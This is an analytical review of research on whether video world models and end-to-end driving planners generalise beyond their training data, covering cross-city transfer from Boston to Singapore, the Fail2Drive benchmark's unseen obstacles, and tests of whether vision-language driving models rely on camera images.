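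A model with 310 million parameters, trained on 3 million videos of rolling balls, had an average velocity error of 0.012 for speeds and sizes within the training range. Measuring the real videos in the same way gives an error of 0.010, so the model's predictions were almost perfect. Outside the training range, the error was 0.427. More data did not reliably help. A smaller model's error outside the range was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

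Several experiments suggest that the models were copying similar training examples. In one, every training ball moved at a speed between 2.5 and 4.0. When the first frames showed a slower ball, the generated ball tended to speed up towards the training range. After the researchers added mirrored videos, so that balls moved in both directions, a slow ball rolling right sometimes reversed direction, which the laws of motion don't allow on an empty plane. Kang, Yue and colleagues suggest that the model had matched it to a mirrored video. If so, the match must have depended on similarity in the model's own features, because a slow ball moving right is closer in speed and direction to a fast ball moving right than to one moving left.

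They also tested which features count most in this matching. After training the model on red balls and blue squares, they showed it the opening frames of a red square, and it turned the square into a ball. In 1,400 tests of this kind, the model always kept the colour and changed the shape. Similar comparisons showed that colour counted most, followed by size, velocity and shape. This order would be a poor one for a driving simulator, since an object's velocity matters much more than its colour.

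The models did much better when the new scene combined familiar parts. In a harder simulation with eight types of object, each video contained four types, giving 70 possible combinations. People judged 67% of the model's videos of unseen combinations physically implausible when it had trained on 6 combinations, but only 10% when it had trained on 60. The models also handled small gaps within the training range. A model trained only on very slow and very fast balls made medium-speed balls move too slowly or too fast, but narrowing the gap between the training speeds mostly fixed this.

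### Whether the model lacks a map or loses its place

These experiments evaluate only the models' outputs, and a model with a good map could still produce bad routes. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations inside the taxi model trained on random walks and found a faithful map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could read off the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy. They also found that the model uses the map. When they replaced the internal pattern for one intersection with the pattern for another, the model usually chose the correct turn for the second intersection.

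The model's mistakes come mainly from losing track of the taxi's position. The patterns for thousands of intersections share a small part of the network's internal space, so they overlap. If the signal for the current position weakens, the pattern for a wrong intersection can take over, and the model chooses a turn that is legal at that intersection but not at the taxi's actual position. The signal weakens most when a taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. On ordinary training routes, 0.1% of positions meet both conditions, compared with 5.4% in the kind of test that produced the tangled map. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the correct signal, success on a severe detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%.

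This corrects the original interpretation for the random-walk model but not for the one trained on shortest routes. Researchers could reliably read the position from that model at only 12.7% of intersections, and it failed the detour test every time. The finding is also only slightly reassuring about safety, because a car that has a good map but loses its place in unusual conditions still takes the wrong turn. But it suggests a different remedy, which is to train on more of those conditions.

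Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the orbit result partly on how the coordinates were encoded. The model treated each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so it had to learn which symbols stood for neighbouring places, and it learned this only roughly. Without accurate positions it could not calculate distances, let alone forces. The team trained new transformers on simpler orbits with continuous coordinates, and added noise to the inputs so that small errors did not build up.

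The new models predicted orbits better, but what they learned depended on how many past positions they could use. With 100 positions, a model's activations encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. With only two, the reverse was true. Two positions are enough to apply Newton's law because they give the planet's position and velocity.

The ellipse model also made more accurate long-range predictions, so anyone who chose between the two by prediction error would have picked Kepler's description over Newton's law. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a model of the underlying mechanism could predict orbits radically different from those in its training data.

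### Larger world models trained on real video

Another reply is that all these models were small or narrowly trained, and that broad pretraining on real video would teach more physics. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) tested V-JEPA 2, which predicts hidden features of video, on pairs of clips such as a solid object stopping at an obstacle and the same object passing through it. A linear classifier on V-JEPA 2's features could tell possible events from impossible ones about 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It identified which of four visual appearances a clip had about 98% of the time. The 58% result is weak, although the two tasks differ in difficulty and a linear classifier can miss information that a model stores in a more complex form.

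*Time-JEPA* (2026) measured surprise instead. In each pair of videos, it counted the one with the larger prediction error as the model's choice of the impossible one. The original V-JEPA was right on 50.7% of pairs, where guessing would score 50%. Further training on video raised this to 55.6%, and Time-JEPA, which also learns from physical measurements over time, reached 57.8%. On gravity, however, Time-JEPA scored only 46.3%.

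Other results are more encouraging. According to *PhysForce* (2026), earlier work found that rewarding video generators for agreeing with V-JEPA's predictions consistently made their videos more physically plausible. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) found that video models learn physical laws "to varying degrees". It also notes that a wrong video does not prove the model hasn't learned the law, much as with the taxi model. On the benchmark *Apple-π* (2026), video models could often handle motion under a single law. They did worse when one law's outcome set the starting conditions for another, and worse on real scenes than on simulated ones.

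In *Dreaming in Distribution*, Peddi, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026) tested current generators on scenes closer to street hazards. They collected 1,487 real videos of mishaps, such as a child running along a pavement and starting to stumble, and cut each one at the moment the mishap became unavoidable. When the generators continued the videos, they tended to return the scene to routine behaviour. Their continuations were closer to what really happened when they also received a written forecast that another AI model had produced from the same opening frames. Those frames therefore contained visible warning signs that the generators underused. A developer who used such a generator to test a car's reactions would risk leaving out the accidents that the car needs to be ready for.

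## A driving model trained in Boston and tested in Singapore

The Manhattan taxi models were trained and tested in Manhattan. A company that wants to expand its service has to use its driving model in new cities, and recording expert drivers in each one is expensive. The usual tests reveal little about how well the model would drive there. The nuScenes dataset, for example, was recorded in Boston and Singapore, and *CityGen* (2026) points out that the standard procedure uses scenes from both cities for training and for testing.

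In *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naeinian, Hamza and colleagues (2026) trained planners in one city and tested them in another without any adaptation. They examined whether self-supervised encoders helped the planners perform better in the new city.

### The move to Singapore

Their main experiment used LAW, a planner that turns camera images into a path for the next three seconds. LAW normally uses Swin, an image encoder pretrained on ImageNet's labels. Naeinian and colleagues replaced Swin with encoders pretrained by I-JEPA, DINOv2 or MAE and left the rest of the planner unchanged. Some were public encoders of various sizes, pretrained on general photographs. The team pretrained the others on nuScenes driving images, all at the same small size, with one version for square images and another for wide images that keep the camera's proportions. They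 tried every encoder both frozen and fine-tuned, for a total of 18 self-supervised setups.

The planners were trained on about two hours of recordings from Boston or 1.7 hours from Singapore. In this open-loop test, the L2 error is the average distance in metres between the planned positions and the human driver's positions over the three seconds. The collision rate is the percentage of plans that would have hit another road user.

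With Swin, the planner trained in Boston had an error of 0.60 m there and a collision rate of 0.32%. In Singapore, its error was 5.86 m and its collision rate 6.19%. An error of almost six metres can put a car in the wrong lane or far ahead of where it should be. Naeinian and colleagues summarise such a change with an error ratio:

$$R = \frac{E_{\text{new city}}}{E_{\text{home city}}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the planner did equally well in both cities. Here the ratio is 5.86/0.60 = 9.77 for the L2 error and 6.19/0.32 = 19.34 for collisions. (The abstract has 19.43, probably a slip.)

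Training in Singapore and testing in Boston increased the error far less. The Swin planner's error was 0.87 m in Singapore and 1.11 m in Boston, a ratio of 1.28. Naeinian and colleagues link the asymmetry to Singapore's left-hand traffic, which conflicts with what a planner learns in Boston. But a planner trained in Singapore also has to change sides in Boston, so this can't be the whole explanation.

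### The best self-supervised encoder

I-JEPA, pretrained on wide driving images and then frozen, gave the most striking result. The planner's error rose only from 0.79 m in Boston to 0.95 m in Singapore (a ratio of 1.20), and its collision rate fell from 0.65% to 0.49% (a ratio of 0.75). The Singapore results are also good in absolute terms. The Swin planner trained in Singapore had a lower error there, 0.87 m, but a higher collision rate, 0.58%.

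The table shows the L2 error in metres for this encoder and several others.

| Encoder | Boston-trained, in Boston | Boston-trained, in Singapore | Ratio | Singapore-trained, in Singapore | Singapore-trained, in Boston | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swin, ImageNet labels | 0.60 | 5.86 | 9.77 | 0.87 | 1.11 | 1.28 |
| I-JEPA, general photos, frozen | 0.60 | 5.87 | 9.78 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 1.11 |
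| I-JEPA, general photos, fine-tuned | 0.59 | 3.61 | 6.12 | 0.73 | 5.60 | 7.67 |
| I-JEPA, square driving images, frozen | 0.61 | 4.05 | 6.64 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| I-JEPA, wide driving images, frozen | 0.79 | 0.95 | 1.20 | 2.50 | 3.50 | 1.40 |
| I-JEPA, wide driving images, fine-tuned | 0.70 | 1.24 | 1.77 | 3.25 | 3.35 | 1.03 |
| DINOv2, general photos, fine-tuned | 2.38 | 3.50 | 1.47 | 3.69 | 3.80 | 1.03 |
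| MAE, wide driving images, frozen | 1.31 | 3.74 | 2.85 | 2.79 | 2.74 | 0.98 |

Only one version of I-JEPA had this success. The other four, including one that the table omits, did six to ten times worse in Singapore than in Boston after training in Boston. The successful version also did badly when it was both trained and tested in Singapore, with an error of 2.50 m and a collision rate of 3.74%. So in Singapore, the planner trained in Boston did much better than the one trained locally. Geography can't explain that, which suggests that the Singapore training run itself went wrong.

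With square images the pattern reversed, and I-JEPA did well when trained in Singapore and tested in Boston but badly when trained in Boston and tested in Singapore. None of the 18 versions did well in both directions. Naeinian and colleagues trained each version only once, so it is unclear how much of this is chance, and the best of the 18 results is probably partly luck.

The ratio of 1.20 is also in some doubt. The paper's supplement gives the same planner a home error of 1.38 m and a home collision rate of 1.31%, instead of 0.79 m and 0.65%, which would make the L2 ratio 0.69. The supplement's table probably contains copying errors, because it lists the Singapore results as Boston results for several other encoders. The main paper and the supplement both give a Singapore error of 0.95 m, which is the more useful number.

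### A low ratio can come from bad driving at home

A planner that drives badly in both cities can have a low ratio in the table and so look robust. For the move from Singapore to Boston, the DINOv2 planner's ratio is 1.03 and the Swin planner's is 1.28. But the DINOv2 planner already drove badly in Singapore, and in Boston its error was 3.80 m against Swin's 1.11 m, with a collision rate of 6.80% against 0.62%.

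If Δ is the error that the move adds, the ratio is

$$R = 1 + \frac{\Delta}{E_{\text{home city}}}$$

Transfer inflation here is the error in Singapore divided by the error in Boston, so a planner can have a lower ratio than another and still be worse in both cities. An extra 0.6 m of error in Singapore doubles the error of a planner that starts at 0.6 m, but adds only 20% for one that starts at 3 m. Naeinian and colleagues write that DINOv2 and MAE "consistently reduce transfer inflation", but much of the reduction from Boston to Singapore comes from these planners' larger errors in Boston. Most of them did also have a smaller error than Swin in Singapore.

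The ratio also compares results from different test scenes, and one city's scenes may be easier. That would explain how I-JEPA with square images could have a ratio of 0.90, meaning its error was lower in the unfamiliar city. A fairer comparison keeps the test city fixed and changes the training city. In Singapore, Swin's error was 5.86 m after training in Boston and 0.87 m after training in Singapore, 6.7 times as much. In Boston, its error was 1.11 m after training in Singapore and 0.60 m after training in Boston, 1.85 times as much. These two ratios still differ, but by less than the original 9.77 and 1.28.

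Absolute error also has a weakness in an open-loop test, because a car's recent motion often predicts its next three seconds fairly well. *RoCA* (Yasarla, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports an average error of 0.66 m on nuScenes for AD-MLP, a planner that receives the car's own motion but no images. In scenes where the car had to turn, AD-MLP had a collision rate of 1.40%, compared with 0.31% for the camera-based planner SparseDrive.

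### How much of the gain comes from self-supervision

All the self-supervised encoders were vision transformers, whose architecture differs from Swin's. Naeinian and colleagues also tested three vision transformers of different sizes without pretraining. After training in Boston, these had errors of 3.64 to 3.78 m in Singapore, well below Swin's 5.86 m. Of the 18 self-supervised versions, 15 had similar errors, between 3.50 and 4.13 m. The advantage of those 15 over Swin may therefore have come from their architecture.

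In the other direction, the largest vision transformer without pretraining had an error of 0.68 m in Boston, while a pretrained and fine-tuned I-JEPA encoder of the same size had an error of 5.60 m. Naeinian and colleagues conclude that training from scratch makes transfer weaker and less stable. That is true of the two smaller networks in this direction, which had errors of about 3.8 m, but not of their results in general.

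Only the two I-JEPA versions with wide driving images clearly beat the others in Singapore, and they may have had another advantage. The team pretrained these encoders on nuScenes, which includes Singapore, and does not mention leaving out either city. If they used the whole dataset, the encoders had already trained on images of Singapore's streets before the planner was tested there, and "zero-shot" would describe only the planner's training.

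Unlabelled images of a new city can reduce a planner's error there, as Yasarla and colleagues found with their method, RoCA. RoCA stores typical scenes together with the paths human drivers took, and estimates the path for a new scene from the most similar stored scenes. These estimates serve as training targets for the planner. RoCA reduced SparseDrive's error in Singapore from 0.904 m to 0.791 m when it was used only in Boston. The error fell to 0.711 m with unlabelled images from Singapore, and to 0.492 m with the human drivers' actual paths there.

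A company could reasonably collect such images before launching a service, since they need no labels. But this would show the value of preparing for a particular city, not the ability to cope with an unknown one. Separating the two would require repeating the experiment with an encoder pretrained only on Boston.

Two planners that Yasarla and colleagues moved from Boston to Singapore without adaptation had much smaller errors than Swin's 5.86 m. SparseDrive's error was 0.904 m and VAD's was 1.245 m. The evaluation procedures differ in detail, but not enough to make Swin's error typical. How badly a planner performs in a new city depends on the whole planner as well as its encoder.

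### Streets that the planner already knows

Even results from the training city may be too high, because many test scenes in nuScenes and the larger NAVSIM dataset come from streets that training drives also covered. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) measured this overlap in *Don't Test Where You Trained* and found that 89.6% of NAVSIM's test scenes lie within four metres of a training scene. They divided NAVSIM's four cities into separate training and test districts, trained one group of planners on the original split and another on the new one, and compared the groups on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on.

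Planners that had not learned the test streets scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower out of 100 than those that had. A planner without cameras, which cannot recognise a street, lost 1.5 points. The planner with the largest loss scored 6.9 points lower where a drive in the old training set had passed the same place, and 0.7 points lower elsewhere. Planners trained on the old division of the data also drew parts of the road that no camera could see at that moment almost as accurately as the visible parts.

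On nuScenes, a similar division raised SparseDrive's L2 error from 0.61 m to 0.76 m, a ratio of 1.25, and its collision rate from 0.08% to 0.79%. The training and test scenes still came from the same two cities. Some of the performance drop between Boston and Singapore may therefore come from unfamiliar streets, which would also degrade a planner's performance in a new part of Boston.

Poh and colleagues then left Pittsburgh out of the training data. Two planners lost about 11 points on Pittsburgh scenes and less than one point in the other cities. Löwens and colleagues had earlier left out Pittsburgh too and found no loss, but they used a different planner and tested it partly on computer-generated views away from the recorded path. It is still unclear whether memorised streets inflate scores in that kind of test.

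### Four cities in NAVSIM

Naeinian and colleagues also ran their comparison on NAVSIM, which covers Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. They call this test closed-loop, but it is closer to a halfway house. The planner proposes a path from a recorded scene, and a simulator scores what would happen if the car followed it. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, describe this as a non-reactive rollout, which means that the other road users do not respond to the car. The score, PDMS, is

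$$\mathrm{PDMS} = \mathrm{NC} \times \mathrm{DAC} \times \frac{5\,(\mathrm{EP} + \mathrm{TTC}) + 2\,\mathrm{C}}{12}$$

NC measures whether the car avoids at-fault collisions, DAC whether it stays on the drivable area, EP how much progress it makes, TTC whether it keeps a safe time to collision, and C how comfortable the ride is. Each ranges from 0 to 1. A car that passes every other check but makes only 80% of the possible progress scores 11/12, or about 92%. A car that leaves the drivable area scores zero regardless of its other results.

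According to the abstract, self-supervised pretraining raised the average score in unseen cities by up to 4%, whichever city the planner had trained in. The gains were clearest for Latent TransFuser, a camera-only planner. For the version trained in Boston, replacing the supervised encoder with a frozen MAE encoder pretrained on square nuScenes images raised the score from 67.9% to 74.0% in Las Vegas, from 50.0% to 55.8% in Pittsburgh and from 44.0% to 47.9% in Singapore.

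This is better evidence for self-supervision than the I-JEPA result. nuScenes has no recordings from Las Vegas or Pittsburgh, so the encoder could not have learned those streets in pretraining, and the gains there were larger than in Singapore. The gains may not have required driving images, though. A larger public MAE encoder, pretrained on general photographs and then fine-tuned, reached 70.9%, 56.8% and 52.7% in the same three cities.

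Training in more cities helped much more. With the supervised encoder and training data from all four cities, Latent TransFuser scored 87.0% in Las Vegas, 74.4% in Pittsburgh and 67.2% in Singapore. The MAE encoder pretrained on driving images closed between a sixth and a third of that gap.

The gains also disappeared in some versions of the test. Naeinian and colleagues also tested TransFuser, a related planner that adds LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. When they trained it in Singapore and tested it in the other three cities, the supervised encoder averaged 48.9%, and all 12 encoders pretrained on nuScenes scored 5 to 23 points lower. The weak results from training in Singapore may reflect a shortage of data as well as left-hand traffic, since the city supplied only 5.8 hours of training data, compared with 72.7 hours from Las Vegas.

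Adding training cities may help only up to a point. *Dash2Sim* (2026) found that planning accuracy on roadworks scenes improved with each added group of cities up to about ten cities, then levelled off. Developers may be able to adapt a planner to a new city without recording local drivers. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) used a reward function to adapt planners from Singapore to Boston and Pittsburgh, where they did substantially better than without adaptation.

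### Dropping half of the image features

Another way to prepare for new conditions is to change what the planner receives from its encoder. *See Less, Drive Better* (Mallak, Aasi and colleagues, 2026) builds on Drive Anywhere, a system that uses a frozen vision-language model, BLIP-2, as its encoder. BLIP-2 divides each camera frame into a grid of 256 patches, and Drive Anywhere gives the driving policy a list of features for every patch.

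These lists repeat much of the same information because each patch takes in information from all the others inside the encoder. The features for a patch of sky, for example, also contain information about the road. Mallak and colleagues measured the repetition with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the features vary most. On average over 10,000 frames, 17 of 64 directions accounted for 90% of the variation. They suspect that this repetition makes it easier for a policy to learn accidental correlations in its training data.

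Their remedy, stochastic patch selection, works in three steps:

1. For each frame, choose half of the patches at random.
2. Compute features only for those patches.
3. Fill the other places in the grid with zeros, so that every remaining patch keeps its position.

The policy has to steer correctly from a different half of the patches each time, so it cannot rely on any particular patch. Training changes only the policy and leaves the encoder fixed, unlike MAE, which hides patches to train an encoder. The car uses the same patch selection when it drives, which makes the system 2.4 times as fast as Drive Anywhere.

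Mallak and colleagues trained the policy on rural roads on dry summer days and tested it in 14 other conditions, including snow, night, rain and city streets. The test was properly closed-loop and ran in a simulator with views built from about two hours of real driving. The score is the share of a roughly 20-second episode that the car completes before it leaves its lane, hits or nearly hits something, or turns more than 30 degrees from the lane's direction.

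All three systems scored 100% in the training conditions. In the new conditions, a conventional network without a foundation model averaged 55% and Drive Anywhere averaged 84.2%, which patch selection raised to 90.4%. Patch selection helped most on city streets on a dry summer day, where it raised the score from 62% to 82%. In snow with other cars on the road, the conventional network scored 14%, Drive Anywhere 96% and patch selection 99%. Most of the improvement over conventional training therefore came from the pretrained features rather than from patch selection.

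The gain does not depend on one exact setup, since eight of the nine variants that Mallak and colleagues trained did better than Drive Anywhere. The ninth averaged 79.5%. With features from DINO instead of BLIP-2, patch selection improved results on six of seven tests with animals on the road and left the seventh unchanged, for an average gain of 3.3 points. It is less certain that the gain comes from removing repetition, because dropping inputs at random, an old way to stop networks from memorising their training data, can work even when the inputs are not redundant.

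The policy also drove a real car without further training. It followed a road through a park and avoided cones and boxes in an underground car park, though Mallak and colleagues give no failure rate for these drives. They did not test moving the policy from one named city to another or switching from right-hand to left-hand traffic, so nobody yet knows whether dropping patches would have helped the Boston planner in Singapore.

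## Driving models facing obstacles and road users they have not seen

When a planner moves from Boston to Singapore, the streets, the traffic and the side of the road all change at once, so its errors don't show which change caused them. Gerstenecker and colleagues built the Fail2Drive benchmark to change one thing at a time. Its 200 short routes in the CARLA simulator form 100 pairs, each with a familiar route (an ordinary stretch of road or a standard CARLA scenario) and a changed version of it.

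A driving model that hits a deer on a narrow bend may have failed to respond to the deer, or it may handle narrow bends badly. If it stops for a pedestrian at the same spot in the same traffic, the bend is not the cause. Most CARLA benchmarks can't be used to tell these causes apart because they test models on the same kinds of scenario the models trained on. Fail2Drive adds 17 new classes of scenario.

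### The size of the drop

The benchmark gives each model two scores. The driving score is the percentage of the route that the car completes, multiplied by a penalty for collisions and traffic violations. The success rate is the percentage of routes that the car finishes in time without any such infraction. Gerstenecker and colleagues combine the driving score D and the success rate S in their harmonic mean:

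$$H = \frac{2DS}{D+S}$$

SimLingo, a vision-language-action model with one front camera, had a driving score of 71.7 and a success rate of 55.0% on the changed routes. The harmonic mean of the two, which gives more weight to the lower score, was 62.2, down 23.1% from 80.9 on the familiar routes.

The table gives the harmonic means for the seven learned models and a rule-based expert.

| Model | Input | Familiar routes | Changed routes | Change |
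| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TCP | One camera | 30.3 | 27.5 | −9.1% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 41.2 | 33.9 | −17.6% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.5 | 48.5 | −7.7% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 72.4 | 61.5 | −15.1% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 80.9 | 62.2 | −23.1% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and LiDAR | 80.8 | 67.5 | −16.5% |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 86.4 | 64.8 | −25.0% |
| Rule-based expert | Simulator's own data | 96.3 | 94.6 | −1.7% |

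On average, the learned models' success rates fell by 22.8% and their harmonic means by 16.3%. The size of the drop depended heavily on the kind of change. Gerstenecker and colleagues sort their scenarios into four categories:

| Category | Example of a changed route | Its familiar partner | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour | Lorries or hay bales block the whole road | The same road, empty | −53.6% |
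| Visual, steering needed | An unusual object blocks the lane | A standard parked car or roadworks | −33.6% |
| Visual, braking needed | An animal crosses the road | A pedestrian crosses the road | −7.2% |
| Robustness | Roadworks in the opposite lane | The same road without roadworks | −4.4% |

These averages cover only the four models that scored above 70 on the familiar routes: HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0. Relative changes mean little for the weakest models. For example, UniAD's score for steering round obstacles rose by 84%, but only from about 7 to 13.

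The categories also differ in how well they isolate the effect of novelty. When an animal replaces a pedestrian, the model has to brake on both routes, but when hay bales block a road, the familiar route is empty, so the drop in performance also includes the difficulty of handling any obstacle. The result for behaviour therefore doesn't prove that new actions are harder for these models than new objects.

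Stickers or snow on a stop sign did not affect three of the four models, but SimLingo's stop-sign violations rose from 6% to 33% of cases, mainly because it stopped too far from the line. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ responded better to deer and zebras, whose legs look somewhat like a person's, than to pigs and crocodiles. Most models ignored harmless objects, but PlanT 2.0 made a wide detour round a mailbox on the centre line, about where CARLA places traffic cones for roadworks.

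### A painted road, people in the lane and missing cones

In the most extreme scenario, a large wall blocks the road, and in four of the five cases it carries a full-size picture of a road. The car should stop and wait for 60 seconds, after which the simulator removes the wall. Each of the four models fell from a harmonic mean of about 100 on the empty road to 0. SimLingo planned a path along the road in the picture and correctly identified a car in it. The picture might fool a human driver too, at least briefly, but TransFuser++ drove into the wall even though it also receives LiDAR measurements, which show a solid surface whatever the picture contains.

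SimLingo failed in a different way when pedestrians walked along the lane, where the car should follow them at a safe distance or overtake safely. It slowed down but then came too close and collided with them when they paused. It hit the pedestrians in 87% of cases, and its harmonic mean fell from 98.5 to 19.7. SimLingo can also describe its driving in words, and here it often described following a car or cyclist that did not exist. It had apparently learned to follow vehicles in training, but this did not carry over to pedestrians.

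All four models did poorly when there was a large unfamiliar obstacle in the lane. TransFuser++ did best, with a harmonic mean of 22.8, and the other three scored between 11 and 12. In one example from Gerstenecker and colleagues, the obstacle is clearly visible in both the camera image and the LiDAR data, but TransFuser++ does not detect any object there. Unusual graphics are probably not the main reason for these failures, since many of the new objects come from the same source as CARLA's original ones.

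In the roadworks tests, some models relied on the warning sign or the cones instead. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the main warning sign, TransFuser++'s score fell from 33.2 to 0, while SimLingo's fell only from 75.7 to 56.1. When they left the large sign and removed the cones, PlanT 2.0's score fell from 100 to 0. The sign and the cones are shortcuts, like the logo on the garbage trucks. In training they reliably indicated that the car should change lanes, but the reason to change lanes is that something is in the way.

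Each of these scores rests on few routes. The 100 pairs are spread across 17 classes, or about six pairs per class, and the roadworks class contains several variants. Identical CARLA runs can also end differently. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) ran one scenario five times with the same traffic seed, and the driving scores included both 53.7 and 32.2. Gerstenecker and colleagues ran each route three times, which helps only partly. The consistent failures across models are stronger evidence than any single score of zero.

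### Driving on when the way is blocked

In the behaviour failures that Gerstenecker and colleagues report, the models usually continue along the lane instead of stopping or waiting when a situation is unfamiliar or unclear.

In one test on a blocked road, TransFuser++ correctly detected the vehicle across the road but planned to continue at full speed, and crashed. This resembles the hay-bale crash described earlier, in which the model's features register the obstacle but the part that chooses the action never learned to stop for it. The training scenarios contained only obstacles that a car could get past. PlanT 2.0 lost 69.5% of its harmonic mean on blocked roads even though it receives the true position of every object, so better perception alone would not have prevented the drop.

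Bulat and colleagues examined this habit more closely by varying the width of a gap between two parked cars. At each width they checked separately whether a model tried to pass and whether it got through without contact. In the 12 runs per model where the gap was too narrow, SimLingo and BridgeDrive, a newer planner, drove on and hit the cars every time. BridgeDrive pushed one car up to 55 metres. TransFuser++ and its successor TFv6 stopped in all 12 runs, and HiP-AD stopped in 11.

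Some learned models can therefore stop for a blockage, at least when it consists of ordinary parked cars. But the learned models rarely waited for moving traffic. In a test of left turns, they faced 29 cases in which the gap between oncoming cars was too short to cross from a standstill. TFv6 waited in six and BridgeDrive in three. The other learned models, including TransFuser++, never waited. The test was hard even for the rule-based expert, which had full information but waited in only 13 cases.

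The usual driving score can hide or even reward a model's habit of forcing its way through gaps that are too narrow. SimLingo did this and averaged 52.2 on such gaps, while the models that always stopped averaged about 40. BridgeDrive also pushed through but averaged only 36.1. Fail2Drive partly avoids the problem by removing the blockage after a minute, so a car that waits can complete its route.

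Fine-tuning can make a system less likely to stop. Bulat and colleagues tested a warehouse robot on gaps between stacks of cartons. The released version stopped in all 15 runs with a blocked gap, but got cleanly through only 11 of 35 passable gaps. After they fine-tuned the whole network on demonstrations with other obstacles, it got through all 35 passable gaps but drove into the cartons in all 15 blocked runs. The released version may simply have tended to stop, since it also failed to enter many gaps that were wide enough. Still, a developer who counted only successful passages would have considered the fine-tuned version perfect. Robot arms can similarly repeat a familiar motion after someone has moved the objects.

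If models drive on because their training contains too few examples of stopping, then better examples should help. Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026), in *RoG-DAgger*, found that near-collisions were rare in SimLingo's training data but frequent when the model drove itself. They collected new examples in three steps:

1. Let the trained model drive in the simulator until it gets into trouble.
2. Have a rule-based expert take over, either after a mistake or just before a crash that braking alone can't prevent. For the moments before a mistake, record what the expert would have done.
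3. Fine-tune the model on about 51,000 of these examples, mixed with some of its original data.

The new model succeeded on 63% of Fail2Drive's changed routes, compared with 55% for the original SimLingo. It slowed down and stopped at fully blocked roads, although its training routes included no such scenario. Zhong and colleagues suggest that it learned a general response to an obstructed path. The comparison is imperfect because they also replaced SimLingo's vision-language backbone with a newer one, but the two backbones drove about equally well in preliminary tests. The improvement suggests that the choice of demonstrations caused part of the failure.

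### What the results say about foundation models

Of the seven models, only SimLingo and Orion use pretrained language-model backbones. SimLingo had the second-largest drop (23.1%) and Orion the smallest (7.7%). Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that such pretraining does not necessarily help a driving model generalise.

The results support that conclusion but not the stronger claim that pretraining is useless or harmful. Orion and SimLingo differ in their cameras, training data and the way they produce a path. Orion's drop was also small partly because it drove poorly on the familiar routes. Its score for steering round obstacles rose from about 23 on those routes to 34 on the changed ones, which helped offset a 34% drop in the behaviour category. To measure the effect of pretraining, researchers would have to train the same planner on the same recordings with and without a pretrained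 backbone, as Naeinian and colleagues did with image encoders.

PlanT 2.0 is the most useful comparison for locating the fault because it had the largest drop even though it doesn't need to recognise anything in a camera image. A better image encoder could help TransFuser++ detect an unfamiliar obstacle, but it could not help PlanT 2.0 drive around roadworks without cones.

The rule-based expert lost only 1.7%, which shows that a car can complete nearly all of the changed routes. Gerstenecker and colleagues extended the expert to handle the new scenarios, so its result does not show that hand-written rules generalise better than learned models. The expert's rules also have gaps. When Bulat and colleagues placed a vending machine partly in the lane, the expert hit it in all 36 runs, although the remaining space was always wide enough to pass.

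### Whether driving models use the image at all

SimLingo's descriptions of imaginary cars raise the question of how much a vision-language model's words depend on its camera images. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested this with DriveBench, a benchmark that asks questions about images from nuScenes, such as which way a vehicle is moving or what the car should do next. Twelve models answered the questions with clean images, images damaged in 15 different ways, and entirely black images that left only the text of the question.

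Many models did about as well without the image. GPT-4o still got roughly 95% of its original score on open-ended questions about what would happen next and what to do. On multiple-choice questions about how objects were moving, it was right 59.0% of the time with clean images and 59.5% with black ones. Random guessing among the three options would score about 33%, and people scored 93.3% with clean images.

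The models could guess well for several reasons. The questions often stated which camera showed an object and gave its coordinates, which hint at how it is probably moving. The models could also use general knowledge to give sensible advice that suits almost any scene, such as keeping a safe distance, and the language model that graded the answers often accepted it. In the dataset behind DriveBench, "going straight" was the answer to about 79% of the questions about the car's own next movement. Xie and colleagues balanced the answers in their version, but one model, LLaVA-1.5, still answered "going ahead" for every kind of damaged image. The Fail2Drive models also defaulted to going ahead when they drove.

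Other models depended much more on the image. Without it, the largest version of Qwen2-VL fell from 60.0% to 23.5% on the questions about moving objects. All of these models are now old, and newer ones may rely more on images. A model that can guess from text may still use an image when it has one, so equal scores show only that the image added little on those questions. SimLingo must use its camera to some extent, because it could not otherwise complete most of the familiar routes. DriveBench therefore gives more reason to distrust a model's explanation of its driving than to distrust the driving itself.

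Generating an explanation can also affect how a model drives. In *BLUE*, Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran SimLingo with and without its written reasoning on Bench2Drive, a CARLA benchmark with familiar kinds of scenario. The reasoning improved driving on 14.5% of routes, made it worse on 23.6% and had no clear effect on the rest. BLUE adds a small network that determines, for each camera frame, whether SimLingo generates language before acting.

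### Later scores

BLUE raised SimLingo's harmonic mean on Fail2Drive's changed routes from 62.2 to 65.6. But it raised the score on familiar routes by about as much, so the relative drop from familiar to changed routes barely shrank, from 23.1% to 22.7%.

The table compares it with other results that researchers published after the benchmark appeared.

| Model or system | Success, familiar routes (%) | Success, changed routes (%) | Harmonic mean, changed routes |
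| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimLingo | 79.3 | 55.0 | 62.2 |
| SimLingo with BLUE | 84.0 | 59.0 | 65.6 |
| RoG-DAgger | 80.3 | 63.0 | 68.1 |
| BevAD | 83.3 | 68.7 | 74.9 |
| TFv6 | 93.3 | 70.7 | 74.8 |
| BridgeDrive | 95.0 | 75.0 | 78.3 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 74.0 | 52.7 | 57.4 |
| SparseDriveV2 with AutoAgent0 | 85.7 | 81.0 | 80.1 |
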